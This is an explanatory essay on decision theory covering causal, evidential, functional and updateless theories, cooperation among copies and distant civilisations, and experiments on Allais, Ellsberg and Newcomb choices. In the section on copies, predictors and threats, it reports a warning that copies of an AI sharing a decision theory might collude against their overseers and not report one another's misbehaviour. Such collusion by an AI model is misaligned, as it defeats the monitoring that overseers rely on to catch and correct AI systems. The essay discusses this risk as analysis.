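Option C is not the best on either function, but she may choose it because neither A nor B beats it on both. A stricter rule allows only options that are best on at least one function, so it excludes C. Mogensen objects that this rule forbids the common preference for known odds over unknown ones, which Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments made famous.

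Maximality can also permit someone to pass up a sure gain. Suppose an event has a probability between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if the event does not happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. Yet each bet has negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so she may decline the first and then the second. A rule that judges each option by its lowest expected value can avoid this if she plans ahead, but it requires her always to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were true. Mogensen knows of no rule that is better than maximality overall, and concludes only that we cannot rule maximality out.

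Mogensen doubts that longtermists can avoid this problem by funding work aimed directly at the far future, such as reducing the risk of extinction. We have little evidence about whether such work achieves its ultimate aims, and we cannot run a trial that lasts a million years. If he is right, longtermist rankings of causes lack the support that people usually claim for them. He is still inclined to believe the usual effective altruist conclusions, but cannot find a decision theory that supports them while giving proper weight to the long term and to our uncertainty.

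The weakest step is the claim that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread widely enough to include at least one probability function favouring each option. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove this and relies largely on intuition. The claim is more convincing for bed nets, whose long-run effects are accidental, than for some choices that fix the future directly. If one option hands permanent power to a cruel dictator and another keeps elections going, elections may well have the higher expected value under every probability function that the evidence allows, in which case maximality gives a clear answer. It may not give one for how to divide the galaxy or which of two decent constitutions to choose.

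Stochastic dominance does not help with this problem. When expected values are finite, an option that dominates another also has a higher expected value. Requiring dominance on every function in the set is therefore at least as demanding as requiring higher expected value on every function, so it leaves at least as many choices open.

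## Should a choice count only what it causes?

An agent who maximises expected value still has to decide which probabilities to use. "The chance of a good outcome if I do this" could mean the chance that doing it would cause the outcome, or the chance she should give the outcome on learning that she has done it. The two are normally the same, but they differ when her choice is evidence about something it doesn't affect.

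The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. An agent and her copy sit in identical rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own payoff. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| She defects | 2 | 0 |

Under CDT, she treats the copy's choice as fixed, because nothing she does can affect it. Let q be her credence that the copy will cooperate. Cooperating is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is, so she defects. Her copy reasons the same way, and both get 0.

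Under EDT, she compares what she would expect given each choice. The copy will do whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0, and she cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and matches her choice with probability r, cooperating is worth r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1, and defecting is worth (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − 2r. EDT therefore favours cooperating when r is above 0.75. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was only 50.05%, because the million was worth a thousand times what the agent gave up, whereas the copy's cooperation is worth only twice what she gives up by cooperating.

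FDT also leads to cooperation, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two agents to calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both will show 7336. Likewise, the agent and her copy run the same decision function, so she asks which output of that function would be best. If it outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 1. If it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets 0. FDT doesn't treat mere correlation this way. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

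*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the three theories as different ways of calculating expected utility, E[U]. Here "do" means setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter would.

- **CDT:** E[U | do(act), observations]
- **EDT:** E[U | act, observations]
- **FDT:** E[U | do(decision rule)]

CDT treats the act as set from outside, which cuts its link to the agent's decision rule, so the act is not evidence about the copy. EDT keeps the link, so the act is evidence about the rule and therefore about the copy. Under FDT, the agent sets the rule itself, and everything that runs the same rule changes with it.

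FDT calculations require asking what would happen if a function that outputs "cooperate" on some input gave "defect" instead. The function's output is a matter of logic, so this is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7,000. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nobody has a satisfactory account of such questions, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. It matters little with an exact copy, where the answer is obvious, but it is a serious problem with agents who are only somewhat alike, because FDT then gives no clear way to tell how far one's choice determines theirs.

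### Dominance and the smoking lesion

The simplest argument for CDT is dominance. Whatever the copy does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. A friend who could see into the copy's room and wanted the agent to get as much as possible would advise her to defect, whether the copy cooperated or defected. If she knows what the advice will be, she can follow it without waiting to hear it.

But the student who used dominance reasoning to decide not to study went wrong because her results depended on her choice. Dominance reasoning is safe here only if the dependence that matters is causal, which defenders of the other theories deny. Defenders of CDT therefore need an independent reason to count only causal dependence.

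The smoking lesion, a case that the philosopher Brian Skyrms described in 1980, seems to provide one. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries both makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent values smoking at 1,000 and not dying of cancer at 1,000,000. Suppose 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of non-smokers do. A smoker then has a 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 79.4% chance of cancer, and a non-smoker has a 20.6% chance. If the agent puts these figures directly into the EDT formula, smoking is worth 1,000 + 0.206 × 1,000,000 = 207,000 and refraining is worth 794,000, so she refrains. But refraining does not improve her health. She either has the lesion or doesn't, and in both cases she is 1,000 better off if she smokes, as CDT recommends.

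Defenders of EDT usually reply with the "tickle" defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent who notices the urge already has evidence that she has the lesion. Among people who share her urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain. Smoking would therefore give her no further evidence of the lesion, so under EDT she should smoke after all. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger defends a modest version of this idea, using a model of how a rational agent deliberates.

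The tickle defence assumes that the agent can detect whatever is influencing her decision, and people often can't. It may also apply to Newcomb's problem, because an agent who knows her own mind well enough would learn nothing new from her act there either. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. He thinks an agent who follows EDT would learn to take both boxes unless the predictor knows her action better than she does. So EDT differs less from CDT the better the tickle defence works.

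*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) presents a case against EDT that involves neither a lesion nor a predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell flashes red or green. Red is 90% likely if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash is red. The captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

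He now sees red. If he doesn't pay, he is 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, the flash is slightly weaker evidence, because he might have rigged it earlier, and his confidence drops to about 87% on one natural way of dividing his credence between the rounds. Under EDT he should pay if he dreads torture enough, although paying only weakens the evidence and doesn't affect whether he faces torture. Under CDT and FDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the argument depends on a disputed view about how people should update when they don't know which round they are in. If that view is right, the example shows that under EDT people should sometimes pay for better news even when paying doesn't change the facts.

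These cases count against EDT, but they don't show that CDT is right. FDT gives the same answers as CDT about the lesion and about John, but it recommends cooperating with the copy.

### Why aren't the two-boxers rich?

The oldest complaint against CDT is that its followers end up with less money. In Newcomb's problem, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who takes both, as CDT recommends, leaves with $1,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that the people who took both boxes got all the money available to them, because the opaque box was already empty when they arrived, and that the people who took one box could have had another $1,000 by taking both.

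A predictor could reward any foolish rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that enriches people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, which is no argument for choosing alphabetically. They think Newcomb's problem is different because the reward depends only on which boxes the predictor expects the agent to take. She can use any method to choose, and she gets the money if she predictably takes one box.

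They also point out that an agent who follows CDT would treat the two cases differently if she could bind herself early enough. Before the prediction, she would sign a contract to take one box, but she would not sign one that forbids her to smoke, since signing it would have no effect on the lesion. This undermines the argument that taking one box must be a mistake because refusing to smoke is one, but it doesn't settle what she should do if she signed no contract.

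The copy case is harder for CDT because its defenders can't blame the result on a predictor. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that her copy will defect. The CDT formula then values cooperating at 2 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.98, although she knows that if she cooperates she will get exactly 1. A causal decision theorist can reply that the formula is meant only to compare what her options cause, not to forecast her payoff, and that two rational people often both do badly in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. That is a good reply when the players are strangers. But an exact copy can't cooperate while she defects, so it is odd to defect because of a comparison that includes that outcome.

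*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies one way a follower of CDT might take one box without changing her theory. Perhaps the predictor works by simulating her, and she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. With a credence of 50% in each, CDT recommends taking one box, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

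Cooper and colleagues prove that, in a wide range of problems, similar beliefs can make the policy that was best in advance acceptable under CDT. The method can fail when the other party's behaviour jumps in response to small changes in the agent's policy. It also works only if the simulated agent cares what the real one receives, so it gives two selfish copies no reason to cooperate.

### Paying after the coin has landed

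UDT recommends more than cooperating with copies, as a puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs her $100 and gets her nothing. She refuses under CDT and EDT because she knows how the coin landed, and her choice can neither cause heads nor be evidence of it. She pays under UDT because it tells her to follow the policy that was best before she saw the coin. Philosophers and AI researchers call such a theory *updateless*.

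Refusing looks less sensible in Parfit's hitchhiker, another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if the driver believes that she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent counts dying as a loss of $1,000,000. A policy of paying costs her 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. A policy of refusing costs her $990,000 on average, because the driver leaves her behind 99% of the time. Yet once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money.

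Updatelessness also removes the incentive to avoid information. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT would pay to avoid seeing inside the opaque box before she chooses. She knows that if she saw the contents, she would take both boxes, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

The drawback is that an updateless agent will sometimes choose an option she knows is worse for her. In the mugging, she has no rescue to repay, and she gives up $100 for the sake of a heads result that she knows did not happen. Someone can admire the policy and still think that paying is a mistake.

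A bigger difficulty is deciding which beliefs to judge policies by. If h was the chance of heads, paying was the better policy when h × 10,000 > (1 − h) × 100, or when h was above about 1%. For a coin, the natural value of h is one half. But suppose the predictor uses the millionth digit of pi, with an even digit counting as heads, and the digit turns out to be odd. An agent who judges the policies as if she did not yet know the digit gives heads a 50% chance and pays, while one who judges them as if she knew all of arithmetic gives heads no chance and refuses. She may never have known about the offer without also knowing the digit, so nobody might ever have been in the first position.

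Using the beliefs an agent actually held at an earlier time isn't obviously better. A woman who grew up in a religion she now rejects would have to judge her policies partly by doctrines she thinks are false. In the exchange, Demski asks how much information an updateless agent should ignore, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or only a series of partly coherent beliefs. He considers it reasonable to think that updatelessness is doomed and that any case for paying the mugger needs some other basis. Until someone answers these questions, UDT is more like a family of theories, one for each choice of prior, than a finished theory.

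### Three separate disagreements

Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher in that conversation, sorts the theories along three axes. The first is whether the agent identifies with one physical body or with an algorithm that may run in many places. The second is whether she compares options by supposing an intervention, as in CDT, or by conditioning on her choice, as in EDT. The third is whether she uses everything she has observed or judges from a prior. The table also includes timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky that FDT and UDT superseded.

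| | What she decides for | How she compares options | What information she uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One body | Intervention | All she has observed |
| EDT | One body | Conditioning | All she has observed |
| Timeless decision theory | Every instance of her algorithm | Intervention on the algorithm's output | All she has observed |
| FDT and UDT | Every instance of her algorithm | Disputed | A prior |

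These distinctions explain why theories agree in one case and disagree in another. An agent can cooperate with her copy either because she conditions on her choice or because she identifies with the algorithm they share. She pays the counterfactual mugger only if she evaluates her options from her prior, so timeless decision theory, which updates, recommends refusing. The last row is marked "disputed" because the FDT paper presents the theory in terms of interventions, although its supporters meant to leave room for a version that uses conditioning instead.

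Demski reports that people in his circle who have thought hard about these questions mostly agree on the first axis, and that the other two are still open. Garrabrant is inclined to think that an ideal reasoner would identify with her algorithm, condition on her choice and judge from a prior. He adds that real agents are not ideal reasoners, and that naively pretending to be one leads to catastrophe. The theory that is best in principle might therefore be dangerous to build into an institution.

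### Copies, predictors and threats

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, but AI systems might do so often. MacDermott and colleagues point out that others can copy or inspect an AI's source code and weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. If many copies of one AI run the settlement of space, their decision theory could matter a great deal.

The choice of decision theory would matter less if all the copies had the same impartial goal, because they would rank outcomes in the same way and an act that helped another copy would count as a benefit under CDT too. Suppose instead that ten rival settlements each use a copy of the same AI, and each copy's goal is the best outcome for its own settlement. Each can put one unit of energy into a shared defence against asteroids, and every unit put in is worth 0.3 to each of the ten. Under CDT, a copy calculates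 that contributing would take 1 from its settlement and return only 0.3, so no copy contributes and nobody has a defence. Under EDT or FDT, each copy expects the others to do as it does, so they all contribute and each settlement gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

Cooperation among copies can harm everyone else. Some proposals for making AI safe rely on several systems to report one another's misbehaviour. MacDermott and colleagues warn that AIs whose decision theory lets them avoid mutual defection might collude against their overseers instead. The same reasoning that gives the ten settlements their defence could lead the AIs that run them not to report one another.

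Being predictable also matters when others can make threats. Suppose a faction can threaten to wreck a settlement worth 100 unless a world government hands over 10. Once the faction has made the threat, giving in loses less than refusing, so CDT and EDT both recommend giving in if we leave aside the effect on later threats. But a faction that can predict the response has more reason to threaten a government that would give in. Suppose it threatens such a government half the time, for an average loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5. It threatens a government that always refuses only 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2. UDT then recommends refusing, even though the faction will wreck the settlement in the 2% of cases where it threatens anyway. If refusing only reduced the chance of a threat to 10%, the average loss from refusing would be 10, and UDT would recommend giving in.

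The faction can reason in the same way and commit to carrying out its threats whatever the government does. Each side then gains by committing first, and if both commit, they lose the settlement. UDT does not obviously solve this problem, because what counts as "first" depends on the prior each side uses to judge its policy.

### Sharing resources with civilisations out of reach

The most ambitious use of the copy argument concerns civilisations so far away that no signal will ever pass between us. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) sets out the idea, usually abbreviated to ECL. The universe is probably vast or infinite, so somewhere there are likely to be agents who reason much as we do but want different things. Civilisations that care about what happens outside their own region could each do better if all of them spent some resources on the others' goals.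 They cannot negotiate or check what the others do, but if we decide to share, that is evidence that agents who reason like us have decided to share too.

Suppose, in the spirit of Treutlein's model, that our civilisation and a distant one each control 100 units of resources, which each can spend on either civilisation's goals. Spending x units on a goal in one region produces √x units of value, so the first units do the most good. If each civilisation spends everything on its own goals, each gets √100 = 10 units of value, but if each spends half on the other's goals, each gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

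Under CDT, our civilisation gives nothing, because what the other one does is fixed and any gift only reduces what we get here. Under EDT, how much we give depends on how closely the two decisions are linked. Suppose the other civilisation gives nothing if we give nothing, and matches our gift with probability c if we do give. Giving away a share s of our resources is worth 10 × √(1 − s) + c × 10 × √s to us, which is highest when s = c² / (1 + c²).

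| Chance that the others match us | Best share to give away | Value to us |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 14.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 11.2 |
| 10% | about 1% | 10.05 |
| 0% | 0% | 10 |

So two planners with the same values and the same view of the universe could differ on how to spend up to half of their resources. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the chance falls. At a 10% chance, the best gift is about 1% of our resources and raises our expected value by only 0.5%. Treutlein finds a similar pattern as agents become less confident that others have different values to trade with, and shows that the gains shrink less if returns diminish faster, as with a logarithm instead of a square root.

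DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that an agent's choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. This matters because our gift is also evidence that distant civilisations with our values are giving their resources away, which is a loss to us. If civilisations with and without our values are equally common, and our choice is ten times as strong as evidence about what the like-minded ones do, the best gift is again about 1%.

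There may also be few possible partners. Agents who follow CDT won't cooperate in these conditions, and *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) argues that it would be foolish to cooperate with them, since they would not cooperate in return. Demski makes the related point that if someone votes because of unusual decision theory, their choice is evidence mainly about the few other people who think about voting in that way. The same could be true of a civilisation that shares its resources because of an argument few others have considered.

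Even willing partners would have to settle on the same deal without talking. Treutlein shows that unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, some other outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. He suggests that they might converge on the Nash solution, a standard answer from bargaining theory that maximises the product of the parties' gains. But that solution is sometimes unstable, because a smaller group can do better by making its own pact. We also know almost nothing about what distant civilisations want.

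This ignorance is a reason to wait before giving anything away. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden argues that future actors will be better placed to act on the idea, because they will know more about which values are out there and will be deciding directly what to do with the universe. For now, we can affect whether they take it up. Finnveden guesses that the idea makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how AI treats distant civilisations. The idea might also weaken the case for promoting our own values, since our doing so would be evidence that others are promoting theirs. All of this depends on a series of uncertain steps, and DiGiovanni's objection could reduce the gains to almost nothing even if EDT is correct.

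Updatelessness could push in the other direction. If we judged our policy as if we didn't yet know which values we would have, we would have no reason to favour the ones we ended up with, and might split the resources evenly even without any correlation. But from that position we wouldn't know that the universe is large either, and it would be arbitrary to ignore what we know about our values but use what we know about astronomy.

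### A theory of choice or a theory of commitment?

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, July 2026) argues that much of this dispute rests on a confusion. It proposes that the updateless theories that developed around LessWrong, an online forum, answer a different question from CDT and EDT and so don't compete with them. Decision theory is about which act is rational, while "commitment theory" is about when we should bind our future selves to act irrationally. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial, so Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

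The main test is a case from MacAskill in which an agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box if she saw a bomb in the left. If it had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, it would have put nothing in it. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

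FDT recommends taking the bomb, because a policy of going left almost certainly avoids the glitter and carries only a tiny risk of death. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to FDT, and Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, called the recommendation "insane". On Schmied's reading, burning to death is irrational, and the agent does it to honour her past self's commitment. This reading makes the choice easier to understand, though one reader replied that they would give up money to honour such a commitment but not burn to death for it.

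The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar view in reply. He thinks that CDT is right about which act is rational, that FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational, and that Newcomb's problem shows the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, is reluctant to give up the word "rational" so easily. He would rather look for an account on which we should always do what is rational, and worries that splitting the concept in two would win converts but cause more confusion later.

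Yudkowsky objects that an agent who starts from CDT and makes a grand commitment does not become a follower of FDT, and will lose races to commit first. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for people, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they made the commitment. Another reader points out that a commitment made today would cover only what we learn from now on. This would help with the problem of the prior, since our present beliefs would be the natural standpoint, but it would mean giving up UDT's claim about facts we already know. Schmied also thinks the commitment reading is not the whole truth, and argues in *Decision theory and metaphysics* that the full updateless view makes sense only with metaphysical assumptions.

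The reading works best for threats and promises. A government could adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail even if its members kept disagreeing about whether each refusal is rational in itself. The reading helps much less with what we owe to distant civilisations. One reader noted that CDT wouldn't recommend committing to share with civilisations we can't affect, while EDT might recommend committing to share a good deal. Schmied replied that CDT would recommend sharing too if it counted logical dependence as well as physical causation. But whether to count logical dependence is what followers of CDT and FDT disagree about in the copy case.

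## How do people actually decide, and what do they change on reflection?

Suppose people can have $24,000 for certain or a 33/34 chance of $27,000. In a second choice, they can have a 34% chance of $24,000 or a 33% chance of $27,000. Many take the certain $24,000 in the first choice and the chance of $27,000 in the second. The economist Maurice Allais presented choices of this kind at a conference in Paris in 1952, as an objection to the axioms behind expected utility.

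No set of utilities can justify both answers. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Preferring the certain $24,000 means u(24,000) > 33/34 × u(27,000). Preferring the 33% chance of $27,000 means 0.33 × u(27,000) > 0.34 × u(24,000). Dividing both sides by 0.34 gives 33/34 × u(27,000) > u(24,000), which contradicts the first answer. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the two answers, because the contradiction arises however quickly the utility of extra money falls.

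The conflict with independence is easier to see if a draw from 100 tickets settles the second choice.

| | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% chance of $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| 33% chance of $27,000 | $27,000 | $0 | $0 |

She gets nothing from tickets 35 to 100 whichever option she took, and if she draws one of the first 34, her options are exactly those of the first choice. Independence therefore requires the same answer both times. Someone who breaks the axiom can reply that ticket 34 is much worse in the first choice, where it leaves her with nothing instead of a certain $24,000. In the second choice, she would probably have won nothing anyway. Risk-weighted expected utility permits both answers with some risk functions, though not with p².

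In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a very similar pair of choices. In the first, 82% took the sure amount, and in the second, 83% took the larger prize, so at least 65% did both and broke the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* describes many experiments since the mid-1960s that cast further doubt on expected utility as an account of what people do.

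### Bets with unknown odds

Allais's gambles have known probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg considered how people choose when they don't know the probabilities. He started from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which we can express in numerical probabilities, and uncertainty that we can't express this way.

His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and a bettor chooses between these bets:

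- **First choice:** $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black.
- **Second choice:** $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow.

People commonly bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. If the bettor is maximising expected utility, the first answer means she thinks red is more likely than black. The second means she thinks black is more likely than red, since yellow wins either way. So no single set of probabilities fits both answers. In both choices she picks the bet whose odds she knows, a 1/3 chance of winning in the first and a 2/3 chance in the second.

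One defence of this pattern is that whoever filled the urn may be trying to cheat her. If she thinks there are few black balls, that would be a good reason to avoid black in the first choice. But to avoid red or yellow in the second choice, she would have to think there are few yellow balls, and the urn can't have few of both. A rule that judges each bet by its lowest expected value recommends both her answers, because it has her assume there are no black balls when considering a bet on black, and no yellow balls when considering a bet on red or yellow.

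### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory in 1979 to describe choices like these, and revised it in 1992. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. A loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. They also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. For a gamble that gains x with probability p and loses y with probability q, the 1992 version gives the value

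w₊(p) × x^0.88 − w₋(q) × 2.25 × y^0.88.

Both weighting functions have the form w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These numbers are median estimates from the choices of 25 graduate students. For gains, they give these weights:

| Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 33% | 33.4% |
| 34% | 33.9% |
| 33/34 (about 97%) | 84.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

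The weights explain the Allais choices. If we set the value of $24,000 at 1, $27,000 is worth 1.125^0.88, or about 1.11. In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.842 × 1.11 = 0.93, less than the 1 she can have for certain. In the second, the chance of $27,000 is worth 0.334 × 1.11 = 0.37, more than the 0.34 for the chance of $24,000. Going from 100% to 97% lowers the weight by almost 16 points, while going from 34% to 33% lowers it by half a point.

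Loss aversion makes her turn down many favorable bets. She would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if she could win at least $274.

But prospect theory can also favour long shots. The government in the earlier example must choose between a future worth 100 and a 1% chance of one worth 20,000. If its reference point is having nothing, the cautious plan is worth 100^0.88, or about 58, and the ambitious plan is worth 0.055 × 20,000^0.88, or about 337. The ambitious plan has twice the expected value of the cautious one, but nearly six times its value under prospect theory, because the government treats a 1% chance as if it were more than 5%. Nobody has tested whether estimates from small gambles apply to a decision like this. Still, an institution that copied people's attitudes to risk might favour long shots more than one that maximised expected value.

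Moving the reference point can also reverse a choice without changing any outcome. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. In one group, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group saw the same two programmes described as 400 people dying for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble. The first description presents the outcomes as gains and the second as losses. A plan for settling space could also be described either way.

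These findings describe behaviour reliably. In 2020 a team led by the psychologist Kai Ruggeri asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the original 1979 questions. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though some effects were smaller than in 1979.

### One box or two?

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published the best-known experiments on Newcomb-like problems in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from a database of earlier players, so that nobody would think the choice could affect a prediction already made. Sixty-five percent took one box.

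In the same work, 80 students played prisoner's dilemmas for money against unseen opponents. They cooperated 3% of the time when they learned that the opponent had defected, 16% when they learned that the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they learned nothing. Many students who would have defected after learning either choice therefore cooperated when they didn't know which one the opponent had made.

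Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, even though they don't believe they can. But a student who followed evidential decision theory could behave the same way without thinking quasi-magically. Her choice may be evidence about what a similar person has done, but only until she learns what that person did. The experiment doesn't distinguish students who reasoned like this from those who felt less generous once they knew the result.

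Small changes in presentation can reverse the majority's choice in Newcomb's problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments with a version set on a game show. The host offers the player $1,000, and a machine has already paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. Refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84.8% of 99 people refused, compared with 33.7% of 92 people in the second.

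The researchers had made three changes for the second experiment. They added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information it collected before the show, recruited people through a different website, and asked more questions to check that people understood the payoffs. The first experiment had asked only about cases where the machine was right. The second also asked about cases where it was wrong, including how much a player would make if she took the $1,000 after the machine had predicted she would refuse it. The researchers think these extra questions mattered most, because they drew attention to the million already being there or not. They suspect that people otherwise treat a very strong correlation as causation.

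That is plausible, but the experiments changed everything at once, so they don't isolate the cause. Both also excluded more than 70% of recruits, mostly for failing checks on attention or understanding, so those who remained may not be typical of the public.

The people who took the $1,000 did not necessarily reason like causal decision theorists either. Causal decision theorists usually say that taking the money is rational, but that it would be better news to learn you had refused it. The researchers asked everyone to imagine waking up the next morning, unable to remember their choice. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 hoped to learn that they had taken it, so they chose as causal decision theory recommends without separating the rational choice from the better news, as its defenders do.

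Earlier polls vary almost as much. The table leaves out people who gave no definite answer.

| Who answered | Number | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| Participants in MacCrimmon and Larsson's experiment, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 804 | 90% | 10% |
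| *Guardian* readers, 2016 | about 31,900 | 54% | 46% |

The readers' polls did not use random samples, and Gardner's readers had seen an argument for each side before they answered. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* found that the polls with the most respondents came closest to an even split. The public doesn't have a settled view that a decision theory could copy. An institution that wanted to follow majority opinion would first have to decide how to word the question.

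### Showing people their own inconsistencies

People who break an axiom may be rejecting it, or they may be making a mistake. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms Allais was attacking, broke one of them himself when he first saw Allais's choices, then persuaded himself that he had made a mistake. The axiom was the sure-thing principle, his version of independence, which tells people to ignore any event in which their options have the same result. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine the steps in his reasoning in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Savage also defended his axioms against Ellsberg, although Zappia (2021) reports in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* that he was willing to consider a more realistic system.

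In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a general test of whether someone whose choices violate an axiom is being irrational. Researchers would explain the axiom to people, show them how their choices break it, and see whether they change their choices. Those who do were being irrational by their own standards, but those who understand the point and keep their choices were not.

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives choices designed to make them break various axioms of decision theory, discussed the conflicts with them, and let them change their answers. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms. But it is hard to know how much of this was insight, because people may find it awkward to keep disagreeing with an expert who has just explained their mistake.

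In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of a conversation. They gave 29 people hypothetical Allais choices, then showed those who had broken the axiom an argument for it and those who had followed it an argument for Allais's pattern. Few people changed their minds, and breaking the axiom was still the most common response.

The earlier test had only 29 participants and no money at stake. Economists in Germany later repeated it with 147 people and real payments. At first, 41% broke the sure-thing principle, about equally often in the direction Allais described and in the opposite one. After participants read the arguments, about 41% still broke it, but the violations were more systematic, with 50 people choosing in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other.

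After reading the opposing argument, 31 people switched from following the axiom to Allais's pattern and only 16 made the opposite switch, but these counts don't show that Allais had the better argument, because more people had read the argument for his pattern. Of the 87 who read it, 36% adopted the pattern, while 53% of the 60 who read the argument for the axiom changed their choices to fit it. Both arguments persuaded many of their readers, so the overall result depended partly on who read which. A person who had read them in the opposite order, or both at once, might have made different final choices.

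### What Nielsen and Rehbeck found

In an influential recent experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow before they made any. In the rules, coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes of up to $30. People who selected a rule agreed to let it make a choice for them, for real money; otherwise they would make that choice themselves. Everyone then chose between actual lotteries, many of them picked to produce violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, and they could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

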